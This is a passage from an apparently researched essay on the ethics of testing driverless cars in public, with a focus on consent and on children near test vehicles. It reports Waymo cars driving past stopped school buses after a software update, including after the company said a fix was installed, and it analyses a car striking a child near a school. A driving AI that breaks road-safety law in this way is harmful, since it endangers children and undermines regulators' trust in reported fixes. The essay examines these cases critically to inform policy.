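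That is a good argument against giving cities final authority over everything, but it is less convincing for tests, because a company can run most of them elsewhere. The state loses little if a city refuses a test, whereas a city that has to accept one bears nearly all the risk. Steel also accepts that a state can fail to speak for a group it treats with obvious indifference or abuse, but would interpret such cases narrowly. San Francisco, whose voters take part in state elections, is not in that position. Children and visitors from abroad cannot vote in city or state elections.

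A majority can also be too cautious. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that low tolerance for accidents involving driverless vehicles may delay systems that would substantially reduce risk. Collective consent does not remove this problem, but unlike a single objector's veto, it lets people weigh those future benefits.

It is harder to show that the public's consent was informed than that it was given. Legislators usually approve testing in general, years before a particular company applies, so they have not seen that company's safety case, and the public may never see it. If a state wants its permit to count as informed collective consent, it could require companies to publish a plain summary of the safety case and their record of failures before each new stage of testing.

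### A city that offers notice and an opt-out

Suppose a city asks an AV company to treat residents as Millar and Heppner recommend. The company plans to test 20 cars on a ten-block route with 20 households on each block. It writes to every household, puts up signs, publishes the testing hours, provides a phone number and offers an opt-out.

A patient who opts out of a trial does not get the drug. A pedestrian who opts out could be asking for several things.

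| What refusing means | Who bears the cost | Does it remove the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The resident avoids the route | The resident, every day | Mostly, if there is another way to go |
| The company avoids the resident's block | The company, and neighbours who want the service | At home, but not elsewhere |
| The resident carries a tag, and the cars keep away from it | Both, and the resident may lose some privacy | Only if the software works |
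| The company deletes recordings of the resident | The company | No |

Avoiding the route is hardly a way to refuse consent, since the company keeps testing and the resident takes a detour. Someone who lives on the route could avoid it only by moving.

Letting each household exclude its own block would give residents real control, but the company could not run the test. If 8.6% of households refused, the proportion who would have opted out of the plasma trial, the chance that all 20 on a given block accepted would be 0.914²⁰, or about 17%, and the chance that all ten blocks stayed open would be about one in 65 million. Even if only 1% refused, the chance that the full route stayed open would be 13%. These figures treat each household's decision as independent, and refusals that clustered on a few blocks would leave more of the route open. Visitors, who received no letter, would have no say.

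An opt-out tag would work like the wristband in the plasma trial, except that the car, rather than a person, would have to detect it. People who opted out because they didn't trust the software would be relying on the same software to detect the tag. The company could much more reliably keep their images out of its training data, but that would protect their privacy, not their physical safety.

A low number of refusals would also be hard to interpret. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent* reports that nobody opted out of another emergency trial after the researchers notified the community. That may reflect wide approval, or it may be because few people expect to need emergency treatment or read notices about it. The city could check by asking a random sample of residents whether they knew about the tests and the opt-out.

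Public meetings would reach people who already take an interest. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* describes nine meetings in five regions, attended by 156 people. Attendees broadly supported the trial and asked for prompt notice of enrollment. AV companies could not notify everyone their cars had passed, but after a close call they could contact anyone involved who came forward.

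The city would probably do better to replace the individual opt-out with a collective say in how the test runs. *Ethical Roads* (2023), by the British consultancy Reed Mobility, set out to create a process through which developers and regulators could ask the public how self-driving vehicles should operate. In this city, residents might ask the company to stay below 20 miles per hour, keep two people in each car or avoid a street near a clinic. Any of these changes would protect both people who object to the test and people who have never heard of it. The council could then vote on the revised plan and again a year later, though in Texas the company could ignore both votes.

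## Children near test vehicles

Children cannot vote on a city's testing plan, and the youngest cannot read the signs announcing it. They are also harder for a driver to avoid. A six-year-old is about as tall as the bonnet of a large SUV, so a parked one can hide the child. Children run into the road on impulse, and they misjudge traffic even when they stop to look.

In *Changes in Perception–Action Tuning Over Long Time Scales* (2017), O'Neal, Plumert and colleagues at the University of Iowa had children and adults each cross a virtual road 20 times through traffic moving at 25 mph. Cars hit the six-year-olds on 8% of crossings and the 12-year-olds on 2%, and never hit anyone aged 14 or over. The youngest children chose gaps about as long as the adults' gaps, but took longer to step off the kerb. Good drivers make up for such mistakes by slowing down near children before any of them moves.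 Developers have to build software that detects children and slows the car in the same way.

### How well software detects children

Researchers have repeatedly found that pedestrian-detection programs miss children more often than adults. Brandão (2019) examined 24 leading programs in *Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms* and found this in all of them. Li and colleagues (2023) tested eight newer programs on more than 8,000 street images and found that the share of children missed was about 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults missed. The gap was just as large in a revised version of the study, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024).

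A car's cameras take many images a second, so missing a person in one image matters little, but the relative gap between miss rates for children and adults grows over consecutive images. Suppose a program misses an adult in 30% of images and a child in 50%. If misses were independent, the program would miss the adult in ten consecutive images about six times in a million, and the child about once in a thousand. Real misses are not independent, because a van that hides a child in one image usually hides the child in the next.

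These studies cannot show how well a commercial AV detects children, because the researchers tested publicly available programs on camera images. Most robotaxis also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Outsiders have little other evidence, because companies do not publish detection rates by age. Waymo's published crash comparisons combine pedestrians of all ages, so a weakness with children might not show up in them.

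In November 2023, shortly after California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the news site The Intercept published Sam Biddle's *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children*, based on internal company documents. According to the documents, Cruise's cars might not take extra care around children, and they had encountered too few small pedestrians on the road for the company to estimate the risk. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with a side mirror at 28 mph. Cruise replied that its cars did detect children and had only failed to classify them as children. A car can avoid an object it has not classified, but without recognizing a pedestrian as a child, it has no basis for predicting a sudden dash into the road.

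### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Every U.S. state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on an undivided two-lane road. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and drivers must wait until it has finished.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in, traces the fault to a software release of August 20 that changed how the cars predict other road users' movements. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

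| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | First case that Waymo attributes to the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation after a video from Atlanta |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs corrected software |
| November 20 | Austin's school district reports 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant's mistake |
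| January 23 | The NTSB opens its own investigation |
| March 25 | Another Waymo car passes a bus in Austin |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

Bus-mounted cameras recorded the violations in Austin. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, describes a car that drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district by letter that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the new software, because Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17.

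Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools, after recording nine violations, also asked the company not to offer rides during the school run. Neither school system could force Waymo to stop. Austin could issue $300 tickets, so tickets for all 19 violations there would have cost Waymo $5,700.

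The violation of January 12 had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, driven by humans, also passed the bus.

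Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, doubts that Waymo's explanation in the recall report covers all the incidents. In many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, so it could not have been moving off again to get out of the bus's way. Billy Riggs, who studies AVs at the University of San Francisco, also thinks the incidents differ from one another, but said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. Riggs added that, because Waymo can send a correction to the whole fleet, the cars should not repeat an error.

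### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA opens a recall query when it suspects that a company's remedy has not worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was in every affected car. The agency has not concluded that the remedy failed, and will assess whether it was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

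Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the filing, points out that the total number of incidents is confidential. "Most" could therefore mean 6 incidents out of 10 or 60 out of 100.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports that the company will answer the agency's questions and favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

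The claim about citations is encouraging if it is accurate. Waymo had linked 12 citations to the fault over about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. But a citation usually depends on a camera on the bus and a police force that follows up, and many school districts have neither. The claim is also consistent with NHTSA's finding, since the later incidents could all have happened between November and March.

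### Whether human drivers do better

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman reached the opposite conclusion by comparing violation rates. About 200 Waymo cars in Austin had 24 recorded violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. The district had recorded more than 7,000 violations by all vehicles, which Koopman estimates is equivalent to about 1% of local drivers.

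That comparison overstates the gap because a robotaxi drives all day. In October 2025 NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, or roughly 650 miles per car. That is about three times as far as an ordinary American car travels in a week, so adjusting for mileage reduces the gap from about twelve times to about four.

A comparison with a national estimate, however, suggests that Waymo was somewhat better than the average driver. Blad cites a survey-based figure of 42 million illegal bus passings a year by all drivers, or about 18 for every million miles Americans drive in 36 school weeks. In November 2025 Austin's school district counted 1.5 Waymo violations a week. Waymo's cars were probably driving about 130,000 miles a week in the city, so their rate was about 12 per million miles. But the survey includes passings that no camera recorded, while Waymo's count in Austin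 does not, so the comparison is biased in Waymo's favor. The evidence does not clearly support either Peña or Koopman.

Koopman also argues, regardless of the numbers, that a robotaxi should be no more dangerous than a careful, competent driver in each specific situation. Such a driver can easily stop for a school bus, and a good record elsewhere does not excuse failing to stop. Austin's school police found that about 98% of drivers who received a ticket in the autumn term did not receive a second, which suggests that tickets change people's behaviour. Waymo's cars share their software, so it might be fairer to treat the whole fleet as one driver who kept committing the same offence.

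### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and ran across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front.

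A Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, having left an adjacent 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier. It braked but hit a girl with its front right side. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A remote assistant called the emergency services.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked as soon as the girl began to emerge, and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. According to the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the car had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph.

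Koopman disputes what this comparison shows, arguing in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model starts too late, when the child comes into view, and so ignores whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) quotes Koopman making a similar point, that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants Waymo to release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

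Waymo's figures allow a rough check of both claims. Braking distance depends on the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes as much distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if she had come into view at the same distance and it had braked as hard.

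Human drivers react more slowly than the car, so they would need to be travelling at a lower speed to stop in time. In Waymo's model, the driver's squared speed falls by 17² − 14² = 93 before impact, while the car's fell by 17² − 6² = 253. The difference of 160 comes from the distance the driver covers at 17 mph before braking, which shrinks in proportion to speed. A driver travelling at v mph would therefore stop in time if v² + (160/17)v is no more than 253, which limits v to about 12 mph.

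The software reacted better than an attentive person travelling at the same speed would have, as Waymo claims. But a person who passed the queue of cars at 12 mph would not have touched the girl, and many careful drivers would go that slowly at school drop-off. Riggs points out that many others break the speed limit in school zones, and that a collision at their speed would have been much worse.

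The legal issue is close to Koopman's. On January 28, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the hour, the school and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The NTSB had not determined a cause by September, and NHTSA had announced no outcome by early November.

### Permission from a parent

Unlike adults, children cannot decide for themselves whether to join a drug trial, so researchers rely on proxy consent, which one person gives for another who is unable to consent. American rules call it parental "permission", because strictly speaking people can consent only for themselves. Researchers must also seek the child's own agreement, known as assent, if the child is old enough to give it.

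Permission alone is not enough. The federal rules on research with children also limit the risk to which parents may agree.

| Risk to the child | What else the rules require | Whose permission |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Nothing further | One parent is usually enough |
| More than minimal | The research may benefit the child directly, at least as well as the alternatives would | One parent is usually enough |
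| Slightly more than minimal, with no direct benefit | The research must promise vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | Normally both parents |
| Anything else | Federal officials must approve the study after consulting experts and the public | Normally both parents |

Minimal risk means no more risk than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. If the federal rules on research with children covered road tests, an empty prototype driving past a school would have to meet that limit or get special federal approval, because the test offers the children no direct benefit and does not study a disorder they have. A slow car with two attentive employees aboard might meet the limit, since crossing streets is part of most children's daily lives, but Uber's arrangement in Tempe would not have.

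Philosophers and theologians have disagreed about whether parents may volunteer a child for research that cannot help the child. Paul Ramsey argued in *The Patient as Person* (1970) that they may not, since a parent's authority exists for the child's own good. On his view, a company could not test near children even if every parent agreed. Richard McCormick replied in 1974 that parents may agree to what the child ought to choose, which includes accepting very small risks for other people's benefit. The federal rules are closer to McCormick's view.

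A lead paint study that is partly comparable to a road test led to an American court ruling on parental consent. In the 1990s the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore compared cheap methods of reducing lead paint in rented homes, partly by measuring lead in the blood of young children who lived there. The institute argued that these homes were no worse than the old housing where the children would probably have lived anyway. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court held that parents cannot consent to research that offers their child no treatment and carries any risk of injury. The court later explained that it meant risk beyond the minimal kind found in any activity.

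Companies make a similar argument when they compare their cars with ordinary traffic. The Baltimore case suggests that a neighbourhood's existing dangers are a poor excuse for adding another. But the Baltimore researchers chose the families and studied the children's blood, while an AV company usually neither selects the children near its cars nor studies them.

No company asks parents for permission before testing on a street. Research rules do not cover the tests, and the company cannot know which children will be there. Even if it could reach every family on the route, one refusal would stop the test for everyone, as with adults. A parent who objects can only keep the child away, which is hardest near a school because the law requires children to attend and most families cannot easily change schools. Tacit consent is therefore an even weaker defence here than elsewhere.

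### Child passengers and child bystanders in California

California protects children inside robotaxis more carefully than those outside. Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* (2026) reports that riders there must be at least 18 unless an adult accompanies them. Many parents ignore the rule, and told reporters that robotaxis were safer than tired or predatory drivers and saved them hours of driving their children to activities.

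In January 2026 California's Public Utilities Commission was partway through a review of its AV rules that included children's use of robotaxis. San Francisco's transport authority had asked it to keep the ban on unaccompanied minors because the industry was still young. Arizona allows minors to ride alone. *The robot cars have come for the kids*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes Waymo's accounts for 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix, which must be linked to a parent or guardian.

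California stops parents from agreeing to a risk that they have considered and that their child wants to take, but gives them no say over a test car on the route to school. The state's testing rules do not require a company to avoid schools, notify them or put a safety driver in a car that passes one. The restriction on heavy trucks using slow local roads gives schools some protection, and every AV must obey school-zone speed limits, as human drivers must.

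A child riding alone in a robotaxi faces problems other than crashes. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, a 14-year-old could not book a ride home and spent an hour and a half on public transport. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a Waymo car stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out and stayed there until emergency crews lifted it. Waymo said the teenager had opened the door while the car was moving at 35 mph. Requiring an adult to ride along addresses such problems, but it does not help the larger number of children who only walk past the car.

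### Three policies for tests near schools

A government could forbid testing near schools, allow it only with a safety driver, or make no special rule. These policies deal differently with the two dangers seen in Waymo's record.

| | No testing near schools | Testing only with a safety driver | No special rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives past a stopped school bus | Prevented only if the ban also covers bus stops | The driver usually has several seconds to hold the car | Depends on the software and remote staff |
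| Child runs out from behind a car | Prevented on the streets covered | Little help unless the driver slows down beforehand | Depends on the car's speed and braking |
| Main cost | Lost testing time and experience | Staff | Children bear the risk of faults that testing has not yet revealed |

A ban on testing near schools can be limited to small areas and short periods because schools stay in one place and open at known hours. A ban covering an hour around each opening and closing bell on 180 school days would apply for 360 hours, or about 4% of the year. The hours that Austin's school district demanded would cover about 17%. Losing those hours would hurt a taxi service badly, since it earns much of its money then, but a company that is only testing can drive elsewhere.

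The boundaries of a ban are harder to draw. The collision happened about 40 feet outside Santa Monica's 15 mph zone, so a ban limited to that zone would not have covered it. School buses stop all over a city, so Koopman suggests that Waymo could use published timetables or the district's bus-tracking app to keep away from them. Children also walk to parks, shops and friends' houses, and St-Pierre asks whether AVs that had to avoid schools would have to avoid parks as well. A ban covering everywhere children go would apply to most of a city. But more children gather at once at schools and bus stops than in other places, and they have less choice about being there.

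A safety driver would be good at preventing the school-bus violations, because a large bus with flashing lights is easy to see and the driver only has to keep a foot on the brake. Koopman recommends safety drivers near buses until Waymo can show that it has solved the problem. The January mistake in Austin suggests that a remote assistant is a poor substitute, since the assistant answered a single question from hundreds of miles away.

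A safety driver could not have reacted faster than the software in Santa Monica, where the car braked as soon as the girl began to appear. The driver could have helped only by slowing the car before she appeared, so a rule for schools needs a speed limit as well as a safety driver. A limit of 12 mph past queues of parked or waiting cars would have given a human driver time to react in that case.

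The argument for having no special rule is strongest for a company like Waymo. If its cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, keeping them away from a school could leave the street to more dangerous drivers. Riggs's point about speeding supports this. But the argument works only if the cars replace human drivers, and test cars seldom do. It also assumes that a company's average record holds around schools, and Waymo's did not hold around school buses in the autumn of 2025.

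### Keeping test cars away from children

The main objection to a ban is that the cars would first encounter large groups of children after entering public service. Their software would have had little exposure to the people it most needs to protect. Cruise's documents describe this problem. The company could not estimate the risk to small pedestrians because its cars had encountered so few.

Medicine made a similar mistake by testing most drugs only on adults for decades, partly to protect children, which left doctors to guess the doses for younger patients. In the 1950s, doctors gave newborns the antibiotic chloramphenicol in doses that the babies' livers could not break down, and many died. Laws passed in 2002 and 2003 encourage or require American drug companies to study many medicines in children.

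The parallel with drug research supports testing autonomous vehicles around children eventually, but not at the start. Researchers normally try a medicine on adults first and move to children once they know its main dangers. They also need a parent's permission, and the sick child may benefit. An AV company could follow the same order and still have neither a parent's permission nor a benefit to offer the child.

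Car engineers can also use dummies to test whether a car stops for a child, without putting one at risk. Drug researchers have no such substitute for learning how a baby's liver handles an antibiotic. Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-testing programme, tests automatic brakes by running a child dummy out from behind parked cars. In June 2025 the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's software, staged a test in Austin with a school bus and child-sized dummies. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* reports that a Tesla on its supervised driving software passed the bus and hit the dummies in all six attempts. The group chose the conditions and wanted Tesla to fail, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the robotaxis would use different software. Still, the test exposed a possible fault without endangering a child.

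Staged tests miss some problems. Dummies follow a programmed path, whereas real children stop, turn back or chase a ball. Waymo worked with Austin's school district in December 2025 to record buses' light patterns in various conditions, but The Daily Perspective's *When Training Fails* (2026) reports that violations continued.

A company can fill part of the gap by having an employee drive past schools with the software running but not controlling the car. Engineers then compare what the software would have done with what the driver did. This tests the software around real children at drop-off without relying on it to stop the car. It cannot show how children would react to the software's driving, because the employee controls the car's speed and position.

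A company could use these methods in stages to test near schools. It would begin with child dummies on a track, then have employees drive past schools manually while the software recorded. Next, the software would drive there slowly with a safety driver, at first outside school hours and later during the school run. If a car passed a stopped school bus at any stage, the company would go back to the track, and an outside reviewer would check the fix before the cars returned. The review would have to cover remote staff too, because in the January incident in Austin the car had stopped correctly before a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off.
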